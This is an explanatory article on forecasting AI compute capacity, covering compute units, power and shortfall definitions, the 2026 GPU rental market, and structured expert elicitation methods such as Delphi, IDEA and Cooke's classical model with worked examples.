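# Forecasting AI compute capacity with expert elicitation and scenarios

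## What is compute capacity, and when is there a shortfall?

Compute is the processing power of computer chips. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the word refers mainly to the specialised chips that build and run AI models. Forecasts of AI compute capacity estimate how much of this processing power the world, a country or a company will need at a future date, and how much will exist by then. Governments use them to plan electricity supply and public supercomputers. Grid operators use them to decide which power lines to build, and technology companies use them to decide how many chips to order and how many data centres (the buildings that house the chips) to lease or build.

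Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, and they suit AI because they perform thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia sells most of them, and Google and others design their own equivalents.

AI uses these chips in two ways. Training builds a model. Thousands of closely connected chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model to improve its predictions. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A single request needs very little compute, but a popular service handles millions at once, and its users expect a reply within seconds. Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2025), published projections by the consultancy McKinsey in which inference grows from 16% of British compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. Planners need to distinguish the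 two because a developer can train a model on another continent, but a hospital that must keep patient records in the country needs its inference done there.

### Chips, operations and gigawatts

Buyers count compute in chips, a number that is easy to check against orders and prices. But chips of different generations differ greatly in speed, so a million GPUs from 2022 and a million from 2026 provide very different amounts of compute. Engineers instead count floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where a floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with decimals. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion of these operations per second. This unit can be confusing too. DSIT, for example, uses "exaFLOPs" for both a rate and a total. It counts models trained with more than 100,000 exaFLOPs, meaning operations over the whole training run, and equates 6.1 gigawatts of projected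 private-sector demand with 12,000 exaFLOPs, meaning operations per second. At its rated speed, the 6.1 gigawatts of capacity would perform 100,000 exaFLOPs of training in about eight seconds.

Grid operators and governments usually prefer gigawatts (GW) of IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment alone draws. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Utilities have to supply this power and data-centre landlords sell it, and planning and grid applications often disclose it when the number of chips is not public. Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of computing because newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt in 2030 will deliver more computing than a gigawatt today.

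DSIT converts between the units by assuming that 1 GW runs about 1 million high-end GPUs, which is 1,000 watts per GPU with all of the power reaching the GPUs. But servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment. Nvidia's eight-GPU server of the H100 generation draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, and at that rate 1 GW runs about 784,000 GPUs. DSIT's figures also imply about 2 petaFLOPS (2 million billion operations per second) per GPU. Nvidia rates the H100 at that speed for the less precise 8-bit arithmetic common in inference, and at half that speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Estimates of the same building's compute can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on which precision the forecaster uses.

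Estimating a year's electricity use from the number of chips takes two more numbers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by its IT load, so a PUE of 1.3 means cooling and other needs add 30% to the IT load. Average utilisation is the average power the equipment draws over the year as a share of its maximum. The PUE of 1.3 and utilisation of 70% used below are illustrative.

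| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 1,000,000 GPUs × 1,000 watts | 1 GW |
| Peak power from the grid | 1 GW × PUE of 1.3 | 1.3 GW |
| Average power from the grid | 1.3 GW × 70% utilisation | 0.91 GW |
| Electricity in a year | 0.91 GW × 8,760 hours | about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) |

A higher PUE increases both the grid connection a site needs and its yearly consumption. Utilisation affects only the consumption, because the connection has to carry the peak even if the site rarely reaches it. The same million GPUs use 6.7 TWh a year with a PUE of 1.1, and 11.4 TWh with a PUE of 1.3 and every chip running at full load all year. DSIT notes that cooling can take up to 40% of a data centre's energy, which would put the PUE at 1.67 or more. A forecast in TWh that leaves out its PUE and utilisation is very hard to compare with one in GW.

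### What makes a shortage a shortage

A compute shortfall means that demand exceeds capacity, and demand depends on price. More people want an hour on a GPU at $2 than at $20, and at some price the number of hours people want equals the number on offer. An economist can therefore always answer a claim of shortage by saying that compute is just expensive. The claim becomes meaningful when it includes a reference price, a stated need, or evidence that sellers are rationing.

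A shortfall at a reference price means that buyers would take more compute than sellers can offer at, say, last year's rent. A shortfall against a stated need ignores price and compares capacity with what some purpose requires, for example enough domestic capacity for the health service. DSIT's estimate that Britain could be short of up to 5 GW by 2030 is mostly of this kind, and such estimates are only as reliable as the judgement of what is needed. Rationing is easier to observe, and happens when a seller keeps the price fixed and limits the quantity, as subscription services do when they cap customers' weekly use.

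Queues for public machines are another form of rationing. DSIT reports that applications for a GPU cluster run by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, oversubscribed it by 350% in a year. Facilities that allocate time by application instead of price attract queues even when commercial capacity is plentiful, so part of that figure reflects the appeal of the subsidy. Queues also miss demand from researchers who scale down their projects to fit the compute they have. RETFound, a model that diagnoses disease from eye scans, was trained on 8 to 16 GPUs for a month. By DSIT's account, its developers shrank the images from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128, partly because they lacked compute.

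The definition of a shortfall should also specify a date and a place, because a country can run short while the world has a surplus, and a shortage in April can be gone by December.

### The shortage of spring 2026

Outsiders can observe four signs of scarcity, all of which need careful interpretation: GPU rents, caps on use, waiting lists or delivery times, and data centre occupancy. GPUs are not rented on a single exchange, so analysts piece rents together from scattered quotes. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis combines a weighted average of prices from large clouds, smaller specialists and online marketplaces with its own surveys of longer contracts (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). Occupancy, the share of capacity in use, has a ceiling. Near that ceiling, it shows that capacity is tight but not how many customers operators have turned away. Goldman Sachs'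 *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025) projected a peak of about 93% in 2026 in its base case and a fall to about 80% by the end of the decade if AI disappoints.

The other signs of a shortfall appeared together in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all capacity coming online until August or September, that deliveries of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation on the market, had slipped to June or July, and that some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. Six months earlier, according to the same report, most observers had expected GPU rents to keep falling steeply.

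In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said the cost of Nvidia compute had risen about 48% in recent months. OpenAI had scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free chips for its core services, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were hitting their usage caps sooner than they expected. According to the article, token demand also rose from 6 million a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March 2026 (a token is a unit of text, about three-quarters of a word). The 6 million figure is almost certainly an error for 6 billion, the rate OpenAI announced for its developer platform that October, which would make the increase 2.5-fold rather than 2,500-fold.

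Compute was still scarce in the summer. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reported in June that Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, faced a rent increase of about 94% on its B200 chips, a Blackwell model, when its lease came up in October. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) reported that on 18 August Anthropic was still warning that its capacity might be tight in the following weeks.

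This was a shortage by any of the definitions above. Within a few months, prices rose sharply relative to a recent reference price, sellers rationed supply, and delivery dates slipped.

### Rents, caps and spending at the end of 2026

By November, the evidence on GPU rental prices was mixed. On Nvidia's earnings call that month, finance chief Colette Kress said that rents were still rising and that cloud customers were using all their Nvidia capacity, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Nvidia's sales depend on people believing this. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' summary of that report, *AI算力市場變天？*, adds that server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery, and that 59% of those present at one trading event for GPU contracts were sellers and 23% were buyers.

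Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out part of its computing capacity, was among those cutting prices. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 older H200 chips that Anthropic was reportedly giving up. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported a SemiAnalysis finding of 4 December that rental prices for many contracts fell in November, the first monthly fall on record. A day later, Сизов (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reported in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that hourly rents were holding up.

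| What buyers were renting | Change in rent | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Hopper chips, multi-year renewals | up to double the original rent | since the first contract | IT之家 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | up more than 60% | since launch | IT之家 |
| B200 by the hour, index firm Ornn | $6.38 to $8.92, up 40% | September to early December | Сизов |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | $5.52 to $6.62, up 20% | September to early December | Сизов |
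| B200 by the hour, Ornn | down 8.8% | 8 to 24 November | NOWnews |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | down 10% | November | IBTimes UK |
| Blackwell, leases of 3 to 5 years, one buyer | down by up to 20% | against the October average | NOWnews |
| Smaller Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | down 20% to 35% | late November | Sen |

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different periods and products. Ornn's 8.8% fall over sixteen days came during a 40% rise over three months. The steepest falls are in multi-year leases, whose price depends on what both sides expect compute to cost in 2028 or 2029. If buyers expected chips to become more plentiful, multi-year lease prices would drop while hourly rents stayed high, so this pattern is weak evidence that chips were already plentiful.

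Ornn's head of markets linked part of the November dip to new restrictions on Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips, which pushed capacity back onto the market. One cloud company's chief executive guessed that about 1 GW might return in all. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large blocks with fast networks. He gave no figures, and he rents out capacity in this market and, according to the same exchange, also wants to rent it from others.

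The two indexes also differ in level. In early December, Ornn's B200 price was 35% above SemiAnalysis's, a wider gap than most of the movements in the table. The index firms get most of their prices from specialist GPU clouds, as 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* points out, whereas the largest cloud companies account for most of the demand. At the end of the year, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US rental prices for four Nvidia chips, both per GPU-hour and per million tokens. Rents also vary by country. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that rents in India rose 20% to 70% over a year and that growing firms were pushed into three-year contracts.

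Token prices are a poor measure of compute capacity or a shortfall. Phillips (2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*) noted that token prices and GPU rents, both popular measures of AI demand, had moved in opposite directions during the year. Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. A chip that serves more tokens per hour can earn a higher rent while each token gets cheaper, so token prices can fall even when chips are scarce.

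Usage caps were looser by the autumn but still in place. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised weekly caps to 50% above their standard level from 13 May, and the company extended the offer several times. Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026) reported that a 25% increase became permanent on 14 September. If both percentages are relative to the same standard level, subscribers ended up with about a sixth less than they had in the summer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap for verified customers on its $200 plan at the end of October but kept the weekly caps. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) shows plan caps still in force in November. Caps are an imprecise measure of scarcity because companies also use them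 to sell more expensive plans and limit fraud.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion likely in 2027. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found that demand was equally strong.

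Microsoft's capital spending in one quarter was $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026). Low spending can result from a shortage of capacity as well as from weak demand.

Investors were more doubtful. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the giants to announce a cut within six months. Five of the largest companies had spent $31.8 billion more in a quarter than their operations brought in. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) attributed the strain to borrowing costs and a shortage of power, and reported that demand was holding up.

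In December 2026, whether there was a compute shortfall depended on how it was measured and what kind of compute was needed. Judged by hourly rents, compute was scarcer than in September. But the owner of a few hundred GPUs might have struggled to rent them out, while a customer who wanted tens of thousands in one well-connected building might still have had to wait.

### Why planners have to look years ahead

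New capacity depends on a long supply chain, and the slowest step determines when it is ready. Getting the chips alone can take more than a year. In June 2026, Baseten's chief executive said the wait for 1,000 GPUs was 12 to 15 months. GPUs also need memory, which only a handful of manufacturers supply. Liu's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* attributes the jump in AI server prices in mid-2026 to a limited supply of memory chips and other components. New factories for GPUs or memory chips take several years to build.

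Data centres and their power supply take longer to deliver than chips. DSIT puts the total lead time for a British data centre at over two years and attributes this to planning delays. Help Net Security's *Power shortages could slow AI data center expansion*, reporting an analysis by the operator NTT Data, describes years-long waits for large transformers, which step high-voltage power down for use on site. Switchgear is also slow to arrive, and a project with land, permits and finance still has to wait for the utility to deliver electricity. Chip supply and data-centre construction can also grow at different rates. S&P's research arm estimates that the world will need more than 60 GW of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship.

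Companies therefore commit money long before they know what the market will be like. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will start paying rent on data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40 years. But the GPU rental market went from an expected glut to an acute shortage in about six months, and about eight months later there was talk of an overhang. Today's rents are a poor guide to 2030, and a planner who waits for a clear signal will get capacity two or more years too late.

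A forecast for that date depends on three unknowns. The first is demand, or how much people and businesses will use AI, and for what. The second is how efficiently AI will run. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI assistant, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If many services did the same, today's estimates of chips per user would be far too high, unless lower costs led people to use AI much more. The third is capacity, since owners do not disclose everything they build, and developers file grid requests for data centres that may never be built.

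Forecasters have no formula for working these out from past data, so they use judgement. Structured expert elicitation follows a fixed procedure to collect estimates with stated uncertainty from experts and combine them. Scenario planning describes several internally consistent futures, usually without probabilities, so that planners can test a decision against each.

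## How do the Delphi method and other structured elicitation turn judgements into a forecast?

Structured elicitation tries to avoid the problems with simpler ways of asking experts. A single expert may make an error that nobody else would have made, and in a meeting the group's estimate tends to drift towards the view of whoever talks most or ranks highest. The Delphi method keeps the experts apart, shows them each other's answers without names, and gives everyone's final answer the same weight. The IDEA protocol differs by letting the experts talk, and Cooke's classical model differs by giving some experts more weight than others.

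Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds of questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. RAND kept the work secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts.

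The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2, leaving answers between 167 and 360. Nobody could check whether the true number was in that range. The same problem applies to any panel that estimates how much compute a country "needs".

### A Delphi study, step by step

The organiser, usually called the facilitator, starts by choosing a panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend five to 20 people with different specialities, because people from one speciality tend to overlook the same things. A panel on AI compute would ideally include someone who buys chips and someone who connects data centres to the grid, as well as people who build models. There is little evidence on the best panel size. Two studies that compared panels of three to 11 members found no clear difference in accuracy, whereas Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*,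 formed artificial groups from student volunteers' answers and found that the error was still falling at 29 members.

Recruitment usually determines the panel's size. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to a Delphi on research priorities. Fifteen took part and 12 finished the second round. If the people who drop out are those busy ordering chips, the panel loses the information it most needs.

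The next step is to write questions whose answers somebody can look up later. "How much compute will Britain need in 2030?" has no such answer. "How many gigawatts of IT load will AI data centres in Britain have in operation on 31 December 2030, according to a named public source?" does, provided that the source exists and defines an AI data centre. The question specifies IT load because an expert who thinks of grid power would otherwise give a higher figure than a colleague who means IT load, even if both expect the same capacity.

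Small differences in wording can change answers a lot. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it "to the extent of allowing radicals to hold meetings". They advise facilitators to define terms briefly, avoid loaded words and leave out irrelevant facts.

A good questionnaire also asks for uncertainty, usually as quantiles. An expert whose 5% quantile is 90 GW thinks there is a 5% chance that the quantity will be below 90 GW. The 50% quantile is the median. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and Rowe and Wright warn that asking for the median first makes this worse, because experts then adjust too little from it. It is better to ask for the low and high values first.

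It also helps to ask how often something happens before asking about a particular case. Rowe and Wright cite a study in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survive. An expert on data centres could first estimate what share of past projects opened on time, then judge the current one.

In the first round of a classical Delphi study, the experts list the issues they think matter, and the facilitator turns the list into a questionnaire. Most later studies skip this step and start with a finished questionnaire. Either way, the experts answer alone and anonymously, so a junior analyst can disagree with a famous one, who can later change position without embarrassment.

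The facilitator then works out the median and the quartiles (the 25% and 75% points of the panel's answers) and sends them back. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), Olaf Helmer, credited as Helmer-Hirschberg, described a sequence of four questionnaires in which anyone outside the middle half of the answers had to defend their estimate or reconsider it. Rowe and Wright would ask everybody for reasons, since two experts can both answer 120 GW on different grounds. As OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out, the facilitator has to pass on whatever information matters because the experts never meet. This gives the facilitator a good deal of power over the result.

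After seeing the feedback, the experts answer again, and may keep their original figure. Rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, even if the experts still disagree. An expert with good grounds for an unusual estimate should still hold it at the end. Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds with set questions are generally enough. In one experiment they cite, accuracy rose until round four, and in another it peaked in round three and then fell.

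The forecast is the median or mean of the answers in the last round. The final report should also give the spread of answers, the reasons behind the outlying ones and the number of people who dropped out. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique written at RAND itself, complained that most Delphi reports left out the spread of the first round, and that graphs showing only the middle half of the answers hid the rest.

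### Five estimates of 2030 capacity

Suppose five experts estimate the world's AI capacity in 2030 at 80, 100, 120, 200 and 400 GW. (These numbers are invented, and the next section covers real panels' estimates.) The median is 120 GW. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by five, is 180 GW. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 150 GW. Leaving out the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest gives 140 GW.

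The same five judgements therefore support forecasts that differ by 60 GW, depending only on which average the facilitator chooses. The arithmetic mean is the most sensitive to the 400 GW estimate. The geometric mean treats doubling the true value and halving it as equally large errors, which suits quantities people judge by ratio. Dalkey found this pattern in the students' first answers, whose logarithms closely followed a bell curve. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The median ignores how far out the extremes are. Each choice is defensible, but the facilitator should make it before seeing the answers.

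What a second round does depends on why people move. The table shows two possibilities.

| Round | Estimates (GW) | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 80, 100, 120, 200, 400 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
| Round two, if everyone moves halfway to the median | 100, 110, 120, 160, 260 | 120 | 141 | 150 |
| Round two, if the highest expert's reasons persuade others | 90, 130, 150, 200, 300 | 150 | 160 | 174 |

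When every expert drifts towards the middle, the range halves but the median does not change. As Dalkey pointed out, the median changes only when somebody crosses it. In the last row, the expert who said 400 GW has perhaps pointed out chip orders that the others had not counted. Two of them raise their estimates past 120, and the median rises by a quarter. The drifting panel looks more united, but only the last row contains new information about 2030.

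### IDEA: letting the experts talk

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues, then mostly at the University of Melbourne, developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for problems in ecology and biosecurity where data are scarce. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. The facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names and leads a discussion by email, by telephone or in person. The discussion is meant to clarify the question and bring out evidence that only some experts had, and the experts need not agree. Each expert then makes a second, private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically.

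Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator must first convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 150 GW, with 70% confidence in a range of 100 to 250 GW. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies each side's distance from the best estimate by 90/70, which gives about 86 to 279 GW. This rough rule assumes that a range's width grows in proportion to its confidence level. It widens narrow ranges given with low confidence, so they better reflect the expert's uncertainty.

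It is unclear whether discussion improves on written feedback. IDEA closely resembles an older method, the nominal group technique, in which people also estimate, talk and estimate again. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which that technique beat Delphi, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. Talking lets an expert explain a complicated point about transformers or chip packaging, but it also brings back some of the influence of the most eloquent person. Delphi is easier to arrange, because the experts don't all have to be free at the same time.

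### Cooke's classical model: weighting by test results

Delphi and the basic form of IDEA treat all experts alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also some test questions from the same field, often ten or more. The facilitator knows the answers to the test questions or soon will, but the experts do not. For AI compute, the test questions might cover how much capacity opened in a certain region last year, or a figure that a cloud company will publish next month.

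For every question an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about nine true answers fall between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and what happens. Cooke measures the mismatch as

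I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the stated probability of band i, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in it, and a band with no answers adds nothing. The calibration score is then

C = 1 − F(2N × I)

where N is the number of test questions and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for testing whether counts differ from expectation. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this badly calibrated by bad luck.

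An expert could get a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so a separate score rewards narrow ones:

Information = (1/N) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ is the share of question j's plausible range that lies in band i. If the expert's 5% to 95% interval covers the middle half of the plausible range, with the median in the centre, the information score is 0.37. If it covers only the middle quarter, the score is 0.95.

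Each expert's weight is the calibration score C multiplied by the information score, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The facilitator then scales the weights so they add up to one. Calibration varies over several powers of ten and information much less, so no expert can make up for bad calibration by giving precise estimates. In the invented example, ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05 might give these results.

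| 2030 estimate | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GW | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 100 GW | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 120 GW | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | about 0.5 |
| 200 GW | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | about 0.5 |
| 400 GW | 3, 3, 1, 3 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 0 |

Three experts get no weight because the true values repeatedly fell outside their narrow ranges. Even without the cut-off, they would have shared only about 3% of the weight. The other two get about equal weight, since the first is slightly better calibrated and the second slightly more informative. The geometric mean of their estimates is 155 GW.

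Someone organising a compute forecast might hesitate to weight experts by performance, because the 400 GW expert may be a poor judge of uncertainty and still be the only one who knows about a large unannounced project. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights because reliable records of past performance rarely exist, a strong record may be luck, and the new problem may differ from the old ones. Test questions can supply the missing records, but they cannot establish that skill at judging last year's construction carries over to demand in 2030.

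People's ratings of their own expertise can't replace a test of their accuracy. Rowe and Wright list several studies that found no link between how expert people said they were and how well they did. Dalkey had more success averaging a group's self-ratings on each question. The averages helped to show which of the group's answers were likely to be accurate.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

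When experts give whole distributions, the facilitator can combine them by averaging either probabilities or quantiles. To average probabilities, the facilitator chooses a capacity level and averages the chances the experts give of capacity staying below it. To average quantiles, the facilitator separately averages the experts' 5% values, their medians and their 95% values.

Suppose each of the five experts is 90% sure that their estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true capacity, so the first expert's range is 53 to 120 GW and the last expert's is 267 to 600 GW. Suppose also that their uncertainty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the capacity follows a bell curve. The combined forecasts are as follows.

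| Method | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, averaging quantiles | 120 GW | 180 GW | 270 GW |
| Equal weights, averaging probabilities | 65 GW | 130 GW | 470 GW |
| Cooke's weights, averaging probabilities | 87 GW | 155 GW | 275 GW |

Averaging quantiles keeps the typical width of one expert's range but leaves out the disagreement between experts. Each expert here was sure to within a factor of 1.5, so the combined forecast has an equally narrow range, although the experts' ranges hardly overlap. Averaging probabilities includes both the experts' individual uncertainty and their disagreement. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of the combined forecast is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their medians. In this example, its standard deviation is about two and a half times that of any one expert.

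The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles matters to anyone sizing a power line. The expert who forecast 400 GW puts the chance of more than 300 GW at 88%, the expert who forecast 200 GW puts it at 5%, and the other three put it near zero. Averaging these probabilities gives 19%, while averaging the quantiles gives 2%. Both methods give the same mean, about 186 GW, so a planner who looked only at the mean would miss the difference.

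The extra width from averaging probabilities is a useful correction when experts' own ranges are too narrow, but it can make the combined forecast too wide if each expert is well calibrated. Experts are usually overconfident, so averaging probabilities is the safer default for forecasting capacity several years ahead. Dalkey's data also support a wider forecast. In two experiments, he asked students for quartiles as well as a best guess and added up the resulting distributions. The sum was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses, so a survey that collects only single numbers can greatly understate its panel's uncertainty.

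### How accurate are the results?

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), the most cited evidence for Delphi, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other group methods and counted how often Delphi did better. Delphi did better than "statistical groups", whose members answer once without feedback, in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. It showed no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

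The 12 wins are weaker evidence than they sound. Rowe and Wright report that five of the studies found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may describe the same data. The other seven gave only partial support because the gain was not significant, appeared on most but not all questions, or depended on conditions. In one, expert panels improved between rounds but non-expert panels did not. In another, Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of the gains.

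Dalkey's experiments at RAND show the typical size of the improvement. He and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive". In a small comparison, groups that received written feedback through questionnaires were closer to the true answer than groups that talked face to face on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance.

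Dalkey describes a study by Robert Campbell that is closer to real forecasting. Graduate students, some of them with business experience, made short-term forecasts of 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could use any method were more accurate on two. When the Delphi groups met to discuss some of their forecasts, most of the answers got worse.

In an experiment by Klaus Brockhoff, Delphi groups were more accurate than discussion groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder. Rowe and Wright also note that experts are generally better at estimating current levels than at predicting change. This suggests that a panel would estimate today's AI capacity, which is itself uncertain, more accurately than capacity in 2030.

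Nearly all of this research used simplified versions of Delphi, often with students, two or three rounds and no exchange of reasons. Rowe and Wright think this may lead researchers to underrate the method, because uninformed people have little of value to exchange. They may be right, but these conditions also make the favourable count weak evidence about panels of specialists who forecast several years ahead.

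Sackman had been much more critical in 1974, after judging about 150 Delphi studies against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments with human subjects. He found vague questions, arbitrary definitions of "expert", no checks on reliability and hardly any critical literature, and he recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it. He also timed himself as a panellist in a study for Bell Canada, and finished the 207-item questionnaire in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per forecast.

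Most of Sackman's complaints concern bad practice, which a careful facilitator can avoid by asking ten precise questions instead of 207 vague ones. He admitted that he had suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Later experiments show that the procedure tends to help a little, but they don't answer his objection that a forecast can't be considered accurate until someone compares it with outcomes, and few Delphi forecasts are checked this way.

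Cooke's performance weighting has an unfair advantage if the same test questions are used both to set the weights and to score the combined forecast. A proper test sets the weights on some questions and scores the combination on others. In 2008 Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, which is not convincingly better than chance. Cooke replied that the procedure was biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question.

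In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested 33 later studies by using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and scoring the combination on the rest. Their score multiplied calibration by information, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted combinations about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high.

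So a planner who worries most about surprises has some reason to prefer equal weights, and one who needs a usable range has some reason to prefer Cooke's weights. Neither analysis shows how the weights perform on forecasts five years ahead, because the true values of the quantities that Cooke's panels were convened to estimate seldom become known.

### Is convergence just conformity?

Answers in a Delphi study almost always converge over the rounds. Organisers often present this as agreement, but Sackman thought the experts were mostly conforming. He compared them with the subjects of a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. People's estimates varied widely when they were alone, but once they heard each other's, they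 settled on a common figure within about three rounds.

Sackman's other example is closer to compute forecasting. In 1936 the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party, which had about 35,000 members. Among people given no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to a million. People who saw the true figures for earlier years mostly predicted between 33,000 and 38,000, while people who saw figures five times too high mostly predicted between 160,000 and 180,000. A facilitator who opens a compute study with one consultancy's projection may get a tight consensus around that projection, even if it is wrong.

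Dalkey's own data support part of this criticism. He compared how far people moved their answers with how far those answers had been from the median and from the truth. People moved toward both, but much more strongly toward the median. The error also did not shrink in proportion to the spread of the answers. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

Yet the median answer improved more often than it got worse. Conformity alone cannot explain that, since people who simply move towards the median leave it where it is. Dalkey's explanation is that people who kept their answers tended to be closer to the truth from the start than those who changed them, so the group's average improved when the less accurate people moved towards the group. Some of the movement towards the truth went beyond this effect, as if a second look had brought out knowledge that people had not used.

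Revising estimates over several Delphi rounds improves a forecast as long as the panellists who stand firm know more than those who change their answers. It fails if the ones who stand firm are just stubborn, or if everyone relies on the same source. Rowe and Wright mention an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which all the panellists had the same information and Delphi had no advantage. Specialists in AI compute read many of the same reports and hear the same earnings calls, so their agreement could easily come from these shared sources.

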